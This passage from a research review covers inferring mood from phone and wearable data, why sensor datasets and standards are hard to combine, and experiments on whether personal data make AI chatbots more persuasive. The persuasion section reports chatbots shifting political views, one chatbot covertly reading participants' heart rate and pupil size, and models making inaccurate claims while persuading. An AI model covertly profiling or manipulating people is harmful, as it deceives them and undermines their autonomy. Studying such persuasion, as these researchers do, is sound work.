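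TimeSRL also did better than competing methods when the researchers trained it on a different student study and tested it on GLOBEM. Its error for depression was 1.43, compared with 3.19 for Reorder, the algorithm that had scored 0.547 in the original GLOBEM test. But Reorder was very easy to beat here, because it did worse than always answering 3, which can never be wrong by more than 3 points. TimeSRL's error was higher than the 1.34 that ordinary linear regression achieved when trained on other GLOBEM years.

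*OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) needs no training on other people's labelled data. It gave GPT-5.4 two weeks of a student's sensor data, the student's questionnaire score from that time, and another two weeks of data from at least 50 days later. Separate copies of the model used research findings to assess changes in sleep, activity, movement between places and phone use. Another copy combined their assessments, and a final copy filled in the questionnaire as the student might. The system then predicted whether symptoms had improved, stayed the same or got worse.

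On 124 GLOBEM students, OAK-Mind's balanced accuracy for depression was 0.57, compared with 0.46 for the best conventional model and 0.33 for guessing. On 40 students from another study, OAK-Mind scored 0.52 and the best conventional model scored 0.44. For anxiety, OAK-Mind led by only 0.01 in both studies. Its lead for depression on GLOBEM was also smaller when measured by average F1, at 0.46 to 0.44.

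The conventional models had only 290 training examples for GLOBEM and 93 for the other study, so they might improve with more. The first questionnaire score alone helps predict the change, because a student who starts at 0 can't improve. The conventional models had that score too, but Ji and colleagues didn't test how well it would predict the change without sensor data. Neither TimeSRL nor OAK-Mind used the strongest language models now available, which might do better.

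### Meeting a stranger

OAK-Mind depends on an earlier questionnaire and earlier sensor data, which a system does not have for a stranger. The system may still be able to infer lasting facts, such as whether the person has a job. But the results from GLOBEM, the eight countries and EmoPhone suggest that it will do little better than chance at guessing a stranger's mood from phone or watch data.

Asking the person may be more useful than collecting more sensor data. *PULSE* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model agent on data from 50 cancer survivors. The agent could look up each person's phone data and compare it with their usual behaviour, since 500 steps may be a normal day for one person and a very inactive one for another. Its balanced accuracy in predicting whether people wanted to change how they were feeling was 0.651 with phone data alone, and 0.743 when it could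 also read what they had just written in a short diary. The diary hardly improved its predictions of whether they were available for support (0.713 to 0.722). Phone data may therefore be nearly enough for deciding when to contact someone who has been tracked for a while, but a few of the person's own words make it easier to tell whether they want help.

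## Comparing data sources: incompatible formats and meanings

A system that can't judge a stranger's mood from one device might do better with several, since a phone, a watch and a household sensor each miss things that the others record. But data from different devices are hard to combine, and so are datasets from different studies. Mismatches occur at four layers: access (who may read the data), format (files, units and time stamps), measurement (how often a sensor takes readings, where it sits and how the maker's software processes the readings) and meaning (what a label such as "active", "asleep" or "stressed" means). Two systems have semantic interoperability if they exchange data and give them the same meaning, which is much harder than opening each other's files.

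### One night on three devices

Suppose a woman in Britain wants to know how long she slept on a night in June. Her devices produced these records:

| Device | Record |
|---|---|
| Watch | Asleep 22:10–02:10, awake 02:10–02:20, asleep 02:20–05:50 |
| Phone | Screen off 23:40, unlocked 03:12, screen off 03:18, alarm dismissed 07:00 |
| Bedroom motion sensor | Movement until 23:04, at 03:14–03:24, at 05:34–05:36 and from 06:54 |

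The first problem is that the watch's app shows her when she was asleep, but not the pulse and movement readings behind that estimate. According to *Wearable Technologies to Improve Physical Activity, Sedentary Breaks, Training, Sleep, and Safety*, a typical wearable sends its readings through a phone app to the maker's servers, where proprietary algorithms turn them into sleep and activity figures. In *Leveraging Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, Ciortuz, Wiedekopf and colleagues (2026) note that such data mostly stay on the makers' platforms and rarely reach clinics or researchers.

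The formats also differ. The watch exports its times in UTC, which is an hour behind British time in June. Converted to British time, its record shows her asleep from 23:10 to 06:50, apart from ten minutes. The motion sensor's clock is four minutes fast. She can work this out if her waking at 03:10 on the watch and the movement at 03:14 on the sensor are the same event. Researchers have to make similar corrections. In the activity data for *Hi-OSCAR* (2025), some participants noted when they changed transport, and at least one had a watch set to the wrong time. The researchers found the real changes by eye in the sensor signal and moved the labels by a minute or two.

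The corrected times show that the watch and phone give different estimates of when she fell asleep. The watch recorded sleep from 23:10, but her phone's screen was on until 23:40. She may have been lying still and reading, which watches often mistake for sleep, or she may have fallen asleep with a video playing. Using the phone's time instead of the watch's for the start of the night reduces her estimated sleep from seven and a half hours to seven.

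A phone's location log depends on its operating system. In *Cross-platform Prediction of Depression Treatment Outcome Using Location Sensory Data on Smartphones* (Sahoo, Shende and colleagues, 2025), the research app recorded an Android phone's position every ten minutes, but an iPhone's only after it had moved at least 50 metres, because Apple doesn't let apps schedule regular background readings. Over eight hours of sleep, an Android phone would log about 48 positions and an iPhone none. Both results mean that the phone's owner stayed at home, but a program that treats a gap in the log as missing data would exclude that night for the iPhone user.

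Finally, the three devices' records have different meanings. "Movement" at half past five could be the woman, her partner or a cat. "Screen off" is evidence that she wasn't using her phone, but she could still have been awake. *Validation of a Neurophysiological-Based Wearable Device (Somfit) for the Assessment of Sleep* (Roach, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes how technicians in a sleep laboratory use brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity to put each 30 seconds of the night into one of five states. The watch's "asleep" is an estimate of what the technicians would have decided.

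Somebody has to make and document each of these decisions. Otherwise the merged record will contain only "asleep: 7.0 hours", with no sign that half an hour of it depends on a guess about a phone.

### How far watches disagree

Studies of sleep trackers usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If a watch and a technician agree on 70% of a night's 30-second stretches, and would agree on 36% by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or 0.53.

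That is the best score in *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, which compared the devices with laboratory recordings. The Apple Watch Series 8 scored 0.53, two Fitbits 0.42 and 0.41, the Whoop 4.0 0.37, the Withings Scanwatch 0.22 and the Garmin Vivosmart 4 0.21. If the chance level is the same as in the example, a kappa of 0.21 means the watch and the technician agree about half the time. The technicians are an imperfect standard, since two of them typically agree with each other at a kappa of about 0.75.

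Validation studies also disagree about which devices are best. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* summarises a 2023 test of 11 devices on 75 people. The Google Pixel Watch, Galaxy Watch 5 and Fitbit Sense 2 had kappas between 0.4 and 0.6, while the Apple Watch 8, which did best in the other study, scored between 0.2 and 0.4. The devices in the 2023 test tended to overestimate sleep because they counted lying still while awake as sleep.

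*Determining a Likely Mechanism of Missingness in Repeated Measures Sleep Data* reports that Garmin watches count steps very accurately but are less consistent on energy use and heart rate, and that models from the same brand can differ. A researcher who pools sleep data from Garmin and Apple owners could mistake a difference between the brands' algorithms for a difference between the two groups of people. Even with a single watch, an apparent change in someone's sleep may only reflect a software update.

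### What counts as eating

Datasets for activity recognition have the same problems on a larger scale. Ciortuz and colleagues reviewed 23 of them, which cover 2 to 68 labelled activities and 1 to 9 body positions, with sampling rates of 20 to 200 readings a second. Seven include no description of how the sensor was attached to the body. The reviewers also examined recordings from four devices, two of them from these datasets. They found the sampling rate in a settings file, a file name or only the documentation, and none of the four stored the sensor's position with the data.

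*BenchHAR* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) merged 14 datasets from 11 countries, with over 300 participants. After the names were reconciled, 62 activities and 13 body positions still remained. The list of activities has separate entries for eating, eating soup, eating chips, eating pasta and eating a sandwich. Only eight activities were widely shared between datasets: sitting, standing, lying, walking, running, jumping, going upstairs and going downstairs.

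Datasets can use the same label for different activities. In *An IMU Dataset for Human Activity Recognition to Support Independent Living* (2026), several participants washed their plates straight after a meal, and the researchers counted this as part of eating. A model trained on these labels could learn to classify some scrubbing movements as eating, which would be counted as an error on another dataset where washing up has its own label.

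Preparing the data can change the task again. *HARENA* (2026) points out that results from different papers aren't directly comparable because researchers choose different window lengths, sampling rates and activities, and treat the transitions between activities differently. Some gaps in the data are also easy to overlook. In one dataset the paper describes, only 94 of the 106 participants have recordings from all four sensors.

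### What the standards settle

The main standards mostly cover data format. Some also let users describe how a measurement was made, but none makes one company's "deep sleep" equivalent to another's.

The Semantic Sensor Network vocabulary (SSN), with its smaller core, SOSA, comes from W3C, the organisation that sets standards for the web. It provides terms for sensors, the things they observe, the properties they measure and the procedures they use. An entry for the woman's night could state that her watch observed her sleep stage using the maker's algorithm, but the company would not have to disclose how that algorithm works. The official version dates from 2017. W3C's *Semantic Sensor Network Ontology* (2025) is the first public draft of a new edition, and *SOSA/SSN 2.0 first working draft* (Moreira de Sousa, 2026) announced a draft of version 2 in September 2026. These drafts are not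 yet W3C Recommendations.

Health apps have a more specific standard, IEEE 1752.1. Open mHealth, a project on shared formats for health data, began the work, and IEEE (2021) published the standard. According to Open mHealth's *IEEE 1752.1 Standard Published*, it covers metadata, sleep and physical activity. An app can use it to report a 30-minute run in fields that another app can read. But Ciortuz and colleagues point out that it identifies the device only by a free-text name and a flag for whether the data were sensed or self-reported. It has no field for where the sensor was worn. Work on a companion standard for heart, breathing and metabolism data began in 2021, and IEEE still listed it as a project in July 2026.

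Hospitals use HL7 FHIR, which divides health records into standard units such as a patient, a device or an observation. Its guide for personal health devices suits blood pressure monitors and scales, but continuous movement data are harder to fit. An accelerometer that takes 50 readings a second on three axes produces about 13 million values a day, or roughly 100 megabytes. Ciortuz and colleagues propose keeping the raw file outside the medical record and storing a description of it in FHIR, including the sensor's position, its sampling rate and the times each activity label covers.

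So far the proposal has been tested only on 67 made-up example records. This shows that the format is valid, but not that two hospitals could exchange data with it. The proposal also requires version R5 of FHIR, released in 2023, while many hospital systems support only R4. Regulation can speed up adoption. In Germany, public health insurance pays for a company's app only if the company meets interoperability rules, which include publishing the FHIR formats it uses.

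Apple's HealthKit and Android's Health Connect let apps from different companies, with the user's permission, read and write health data in a shared store on the phone. But the two stores categorize and measure some data differently. A program can approximately match Apple's "core" sleep to Android's "light" sleep. Heart rate variability is harder to match because HealthKit's standard measure is the standard deviation of the intervals between heartbeats, while Health Connect's is based on the change from each interval to the next.

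Suppose four intervals are 800, 800, 900 and 900 milliseconds on one night, and 800, 900, 800 and 900 on another. The standard deviation is 50 milliseconds on both nights, but the root mean square of the successive differences is about 58 milliseconds on the first night and 100 on the second. So nobody can convert one measure into the other without the original intervals.

Apple, Google, Amazon, Samsung and others support Matter, a standard for household devices first released in 2022. It lets a motion sensor from one company report "occupied" to another company's hub. The signal doesn't identify the occupant, and a sensor may keep reporting "occupied" for a set time after the last movement. The two minutes of movement recorded at half past five could have been one second of movement, with the sensor still reporting "occupied" for the rest.

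### The right to get the data

A common format helps only people who can obtain the data. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products in the EU a right to the data those products generate. The company holding the data must give them to the user for free in a common machine-readable format, with the metadata needed to interpret them. The user can also have the company send the data to others, such as a repair firm or a research group, but not to the very large platforms that EU competition law designates as "gatekeepers". Connected products put on the market since September 2026 must also make the data directly accessible to users where this is relevant and technically feasible.

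The Act covers raw data and data that a company has processed just enough to make them usable. Its preamble excludes information that a company infers with complex proprietary algorithms. So the woman could probably demand her pulse and movement readings, if the company keeps them, but not her sleep stages. European data protection law gives her a separate right to see her personal data, which can include inferences. Neither law requires the company to explain its algorithm in enough detail for a researcher to reproduce it.

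Social media researchers have lost some of their access to data. Facebook now restricts data collection by apps like the one Kosinski and colleagues used. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data interface in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 and replaced it with a library that only approved researchers can use.

By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to internal data, under a procedure that took effect in October 2025. But the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections or to minors, or the measures platforms take against those risks. A psychologist who only wanted to know how well likes predict personality might not qualify. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access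 to public data. The main alternative is to ask users to donate their own records, which few do.

### Can large models do without standards?

Agreed formats might seem unnecessary if a model can learn how different devices relate to each other. Bian and colleagues describe the hope that foundation models will place signals from different sensors in one shared representation, much as image models learned to match pictures with captions. Language models can also read a device's documentation and translate its records. *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Data Standardization* (2025), for example, studies this approach for hospital data. A language model could probably convert the watch's times from UTC and match "core" sleep to "light" sleep.

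Sahoo and colleagues tested a simple form of learned alignment on their Android and iPhone data, which they used to predict whether patients were improving after a new or increased dose of medication. They calculated eight features, such as distance travelled and time at home, from each week's positions. They then transformed the Android and iPhone features so that the two sets had more similar spreads and correlations between features.

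When iPhone and Android data were combined, the transformation raised the F1 score from 0.60 to 0.65 for a model that used location and a questionnaire from the start of treatment. A model that used repeated questionnaires and no location data scored 0.68. Predictions improved most for Android users. A model trained only on their data scored 0.44. Adding untransformed iPhone data raised the score to 0.51, and aligning the two datasets raised it to 0.58.

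The scores are probably too high, because the researchers chose the features and settings that did best in the test itself. The study was also small, with 45 iPhone users and 21 Android users. The method also can't distinguish differences between phones from differences between their owners, which is a more basic problem. Patients were improving in 42% of the iPhone weeks but only 19% of the Android weeks. If recovering patients go out more, making the iPhone and Android data alike could erase part of the signal. Sahoo and colleagues reduced this risk by duplicating the improved Android weeks until the proportions were similar, but those weeks came from only nine people.

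Alignment also couldn't restore missing data. Even after the researchers filled gaps using the Wi-Fi networks that phones had joined, no patient had a full week of location data. Seventeen of the 83 patients had no week with enough data, so the researchers excluded them.

BenchHAR is a harder test because the models were trained without any data from the test datasets. Cai and colleagues tried eight pretraining methods and 12 network designs on the eight shared activities. The best F1 score was 0.61, whereas studies that train and test on one dataset often exceed 0.80. In tests with four of the methods, the average was 0.70 or more for new people from datasets used in training, but only 0.38 to 0.52 when the models were trained on data from one part of the body and tested on data from another. Less training data may explain some of that drop.

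Reconciling the datasets may have removed useful information. Cai and colleagues rescaled every six-second window to cancel differences between devices. If they did this in the usual way, by subtracting each axis's average, they also removed the constant signal from gravity, which helps to show whether a person is upright or lying down. Their eight activities included sitting, standing and lying.

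The Inertia-1 results are more encouraging. Xu and colleagues pretrained a model on data from wrist-worn accelerometers, and it helped to recognise activities from other body positions and other kinds of motion sensor. Adding more sensors improved the results. Unlike in BenchHAR, however, this model received labelled examples from the new positions. Learned alignment therefore seems to reduce, but not eliminate, the need for labelled examples from a new device.

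More training can't recover information that a dataset no longer contains. Large health studies often publish only the overall strength of the acceleration, √(x² + y² + z²), instead of the three separate axes. The axes might read 0, 0 and 1, in units of gravity, for someone standing still, and 1, 0 and 0 for someone lying still. The overall strength is 1 in both cases, so a model could only guess which it was from what the person did before and afterwards. In the Inertia-1 tests, models given all three axes consistently did better, and pretraining didn't eliminate the difference.

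Sometimes a sensor doesn't capture the information a model needs. Bräuer, Cauchi and Strodthoff (2026), in *Foundation models for movement data*, tested four openly available foundation models and four smaller conventional networks on 19 tasks. With acceleration data alone, the AUC for identifying sleep stages was between 0.52 and 0.62 after training on the task, and the best AUC for stress was 0.66. Bräuer and colleagues attribute these results to the sensor because very different models all did badly. Their explanation is plausible, but the datasets were small, with 29 people for sleep and 15 for stress. Consumer watches add a pulse sensor, and the better ones agree moderately well with laboratory measurements.

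A model could learn that one dataset counts washing up as eating if it has enough examples or a note from the researchers. But it can't determine which definition is right, because that depends on the purpose. A dietitian would want to exclude the washing up, while a carer checking whether someone can manage a meal alone might include it. Large models make it easier to translate between formats, which reduces the need for a single file format. They also give researchers more reason to record where the sensor was, what it measured and what each label meant, since a model can use those descriptions but can't reliably work them out if they are missing.

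### Who fragmentation holds back

A company that makes its own watches can largely avoid fragmentation. The five million people behind SensorFM all wore watches that supplied the same set of features, whereas Cai and colleagues had to reconcile 14 public datasets to get a little over 300 people. Outsiders also can't easily check the companies' work. Bräuer and colleagues had to leave out several prominent models, including Apple's behavioural model, because they weren't available for testing.

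Public institutions can build uniform datasets too. Most of the 115,000 people in the Inertia-1 collection came from UK Biobank, a health study that gave its participants wrist accelerometers. But studies like this are expensive, and each participant usually wears the device for about a week, whereas a company can follow its customers for years.

The companies' data also has limits. Google still had to get SensorFM's health labels from people in other studies. Uniform data can contain the same error for every customer, for example if an algorithm counts reading in bed as sleep. A smartwatch maker doesn't automatically know what its customers view, buy or write elsewhere.

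Hospitals, independent researchers and small companies are worse off because they have to accept whatever devices people already own. The same obstacles give people some protection, since an outsider trying to combine a person's sleep, location and purchase data faces all four layers of mismatch. Better standards and stronger access rights would help both doctors and data brokers, if the person agreed to share. A platform that only wants to predict what people will do in its own app hardly needs better standards or access rights, because it already holds those records in a single format.

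## Persuasion experiments that vary what the AI knows about the person

Having more data about a person makes it easier to influence them only if the data lead to a better message. Researchers can test this by giving an AI model the same topic and instructions for every listener and varying only the information it gets about them. They randomly assign people to versions, then compare how much their views or actions change.

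### Supplied, withheld or false

Suppose a charity has a model write an appeal to each of 3,000 people. The charity gives the model the true age, politics and religion of 1,000 people, false details for another 1,000, and no details for the rest. Suppose also that 11% of people donate after an appeal based on true details, 10% after a generic one and 6% after one based on false details. True details then raise the donation rate by one percentage point over the generic appeal, which the charity would otherwise have sent. The gap between true and false details is five points, but four of those arise because false details lower the donation rate.

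The false version is still useful because it shows how much a mistaken profile weakens persuasion. It also shows whether true details matter or whether any message that looks tailored would work as well.

The difference in persuasion between giving the model true details about a person and giving it none estimates the value of personal information, but only as this model used it. In a conversation, a model without a profile also soon receives personal information, as when someone complains about her landlord and so reveals that she rents. The experiment therefore measures what a profile adds to what people reveal anyway.

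Experiments can be misleading if they leave out a comparison group whose chatbot has no profile of the participant. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three experiments on political persuasion by Lin and colleagues in which every chatbot tailored its answers to the participant's stated preferences. A post hoc analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group whose chatbot didn't personalise, and found no significant difference between the groups.

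### The largest test

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest experiments of this kind. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part, and 19 language models tried to persuade them on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then talked to a model for up to ten turns and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across the versions of the AI, they moved people 9.4 points towards the AI's side.

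The researchers tried personalisation in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's first rating and written explanation to the model's prompt. They also trained models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine more facts, including age, gender, education, party and how much the issue mattered to the person. Finally, they gave the same information to a second model that chose between possible replies.

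Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of 0.22 to 0.64. It did not add more than one point in any method or study. The effect is probably real, but it is about a twentieth the size of the average conversation's effect.

Other changes had much larger effects. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, rather than only to be as persuasive as possible, raised the average effect by 27%, from 8.34 points to 10.60. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size, but had different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Two instructions that made the model pay more attention to the listener, one to draw out the person's views before arguing and the other to appeal to their moral values, worked less well than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

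One explanation is that these approaches left less room for evidence. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make up facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of the persuasion.

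Knowledge of the listener may still be useful, even though personalisation produced only a small gain. The models without a profile had several turns to pick up the person's views, and the profile may have added little to what the other models would soon have learned from the conversation. Adding a few lines to a prompt also costs almost nothing, so a campaign might do it even for a gain of 0.43 points.

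### Choosing replies without a profile

Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to choose between replies. They built it by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a person's belief would change. At each turn, the chatbot wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last study. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

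Suppose a man says he opposes a new railway because of its cost. One candidate reply disputes the cost, another describes the jobs the railway would create, and a third asks where he lives. If the reward model predicts changes of 3, 2 and 0.5 points, the chatbot would dispute the cost. The system can make this choice without information about the man's age or politics, or any theory of why the reply works, as long as it has learned how people tend to react to such replies at that stage of a conversation.

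In its basic form, the reward model is a response model. It uses what the person has just said, so two people who raise different objections can get different replies, but it stores nothing about either of them and so builds no profile.

This selection added an average of 2.3 points for openly available models, some of which the researchers had also trained on persuasive conversations. One small model, with eight billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

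For some conversations, chosen at random, the researchers also gave the reward model the participant's personal information. This comparison is particularly clean because the information could affect only which reply was chosen. Here too, the information added less than a point.

### What the 81% compares

The figure most often cited for the power of personalisation comes from a much smaller experiment. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans hold ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether pupils should wear uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the GPT-4 opponents and half of the human opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with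 the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The researchers compared each kind of opponent with human opponents who had no personal information. The table shows the change in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
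| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% therefore combines the effects of two changes, replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving it six facts about the person. Comparing GPT-4 with and without those facts isolates the effect of the second change. Dividing 1.812, the ratio with the facts, by 1.219, the ratio without them, gives 1.487, a rise of 48.7%.

Because of a calculation error, the original article reported this difference as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, published in September, give the p-value as 0.07 and the confidence interval as −2.9% to +127.6%. They now say that this comparison alone can't establish that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

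The widely quoted figure that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time is the same result in a different form (1.812 divided by 2.812). It leaves out ties. Humans were also a weak comparison, because participants who debated another person tended to move further towards the side they had been told to defend. The same happened in every condition except personalised GPT-4.

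Some later papers treat the 81.2% as the effect of personalisation. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) call personalisation a "decisive factor". They converted the 81.2% to an effect of 0.33 standard deviations and used that to calculate how many participants they needed. The same formula gives 0.22 for the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4, and detecting an effect of that size takes more than twice as many participants. In their own experiment, texts that GPT-4 had personalised from people's profiles changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did.

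### Advertisements and donations

Advertising studies have found more support for personalisation, but most of them compare a good match with a bad one. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote one iPhone advertisement for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone reserved and quiet. More extraverted participants tended to prefer the first advertisement. It may have been unusually good for them, or the other one may have put them off. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations.

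Only their last study included generic advertisements. Its 297 participants had taken a personality test for the earlier studies. ChatGPT wrote each person an advertisement for a weekend in Rome, tailored to whichever of three traits was furthest from average in that person. Participants did not buy anything, but said how much they would pay for the trip, on a scale that went up to $2,000. Those who saw the tailored version first said they would pay $117 more than those who first saw a generic one. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both versions, the gap was $58. For Nike trainers, the difference was about $5 and not statistically significant.

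Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, used real money and compared posts based on true, withheld or false information about the participant. In two studies, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant received a ten-cent bonus and saw six short posts from cancer research charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. The personalised posts suited the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity. The falsely personalised posts suited someone who differed in all four respects. For example, a religious, right-wing man of 60 might see a post aimed at a young, left-wing woman with no religion.

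True personalisation raised donations compared with generic posts in the second study but not in the first. The table shows the second study's results.

| Outcome | Generic | True profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness of AI posts (1 to 7) | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| Likes minus dislikes per AI post (−1 to 1) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Share of bonus given to each post, AI and human together | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |

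AI posts with a false profile got clearly lower ratings and fewer likes than generic AI posts, but they didn't reduce donations. A true profile increased donations without significantly improving ratings or likes. The increase in donations is less certain for the AI's posts alone, where it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). In the first study, too, AI posts with a false profile got lower ratings and fewer likes than generic ones but didn't raise significantly less money.

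These results matter for systems that have to infer personal details about their users. The language model that inferred facts from people's ChatGPT histories misclassified half of the women as men. A charity that relied on such inferences would send some people the wrong message, although it would seldom have every detail about a person wrong, as the false profiles did.

Even correct personal details can make a message less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to decide on a budget for flood defences in a fictional city. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued against an expert recommendation, using the same prepared arguments for everyone. For some participants, it said it would explain things in terms of their job, studies or hobbies, and used analogies from them. This version was less persuasive than a neutral assistant that didn't mention the person's background. A warm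 tone, with praise and emojis, also reduced persuasion. Combining the personal analogies with the warm tone removed most of the loss, but was no more persuasive than the neutral assistant.

Because the arguments were fixed, the assistant could use the personal details only to adjust its presentation. A system that used those details to choose its arguments might be more persuasive.

### Heart rate and pupil size

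Besides the lasting facts in a profile, an AI system can receive a stream of measurements from a wearable while someone is talking. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment in which a chatbot received such measurements without the participants' knowledge. The 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions on everyday subjects such as education or social media.

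In two of the conversations, the chatbot received a summary of the readings with each reply. The summary gave how much heart rate and pupil size had varied during that turn, along with their resting averages. In the other two, it received no summary. The researchers told participants about the sensing after the second conversation, so each person had one conversation of each kind before finding out.

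Before participants knew, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it, a difference of 1.42 points. Once they knew, the difference fell to 0.33 and was no longer statistically significant, though they may also have been tired or bored by then. Across all four conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%).

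These differences are large, but the readings may not have caused them. When the researchers turned sensing off, they removed both the readings and the chatbot's instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply. Those instructions might have made the chatbot more persuasive even if the readings contained nothing useful.

The transcripts give some reason to suspect this. About 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 92% with sensing off. A chatbot that has to pick a tone may make more assertions, which could work better on anyone, regardless of what the sensors measure. Models that try to infer a stranger's mood from phones and watches also do little better than chance, although none of the studies described earlier used pupil size.

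A pilot study did separate the data from the instructions, but it didn't measure persuasion. Four researchers judged whether the chatbot's replies seemed to respond to the person's emotions. They said yes 99.6% of the time when the chatbot had both data and instructions, 15.1% with instructions alone, 2.8% with data alone and 7.1% with neither. So the replies rarely seemed adapted unless the chatbot had both. But the judges didn't check whether it had read the emotions correctly, so meaningless numbers might have produced the same result.

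A sham signal would show whether live readings themselves make a chatbot more persuasive. The chatbot would have the same instructions in every conversation, but would get the listener's live readings in some and, in others, a different participant's readings from the same stage of a conversation. The other participant's readings would look just as plausible but would reveal nothing about the listener. Neither the chatbot nor the participant would be told which readings were in use. If both versions persuaded equally well, any benefit would have come from the instructions or from having any numbers to react to. If the version with live readings persuaded better, the signal itself would matter. A further version could use the listener's own readings from earlier in the session, to test whether the chatbot benefits from information about the person's current state or only about what is normal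 for that person.

Such a test would need many more people. Suppose half of the difference came from the instructions, so that live readings moved people in 53% of conversations and borrowed readings in 40%. Researchers would then need about 230 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, even if every conversation was with a different person.

Salvi and colleagues' debates have a milder form of the same flaw. When GPT-4 received the six facts, it also received an instruction to use them "astutely" to persuade its opponent. Some of the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them could come from that instruction rather than the facts themselves.

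### Why the results differ

Chance may explain part of the disagreement. Only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the confidence interval is wide. If opinions in the British experiments had a standard deviation of 25 points, the gain of 0.43 points would correspond to a rise of about 3% in the odds. That is inside the interval for the debates, near its lower end, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

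The studies also measured different things. Personalisation tends to show a larger benefit in ratings of a message than in changes of opinion. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when these matched their openness to experience, but a rating doesn't establish that anyone changed their mind. One participant in the headset study thought the chatbot's points were "quite valid" but kept the same opinion. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that such ratings may overestimate real persuasion. Ratings may also underestimate it, since true profiles in the second donation study raised donations without raising the ratings of AI posts. Even measured changes of opinion may not carry over to ordinary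 use, where *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports much less influence than people might fear.

Researchers disagree about which kind of personal information matters. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4's messages were no more persuasive when it tailored them to people's demographic details. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the advertising studies, responded that they would expect this result, because personality and moral values are better targets than simple demographics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts call this argument puzzling, since party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and are the information campaigns actually have.

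A fact can predict someone's opinion very well without changing which argument would work best on them, just as knowing who was keen didn't help the sender choose between two messages in the earlier example. The fact that party or age predicts opinions therefore doesn't settle whether knowing them helps a model persuade. But the later British experiments gave models each person's current view and their reasons for it, which are more directly relevant than demographics, and this barely helped. Those experiments didn't test personality, and none of these experiments gave a model months of someone's conversations, which some commercial chatbots could now draw on.

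The strength of the generic message may explain more than either of these, because personalisation can add little to a message that is already good. The 2024 review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* similarly notes that in earlier research, targeted messages rarely did better than the single message that worked best overall.

The generic versions in these studies differed greatly in strength. The generic advertisement for Rome came from a one-line request to a model that was already old by the time of the British experiments. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its arguments carefully, and information about the opponent might have helped. Salvi and colleagues suspect that this information did affect which issues it raised, because its style hardly changed. In the British experiments, a model that concentrated on facts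 could make more than 25 claims in one conversation. It could try the arguments about cost, jobs and the environment on everybody, without needing information about which one each person cared about.

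## Experiments that test whether influence requires understanding a mind

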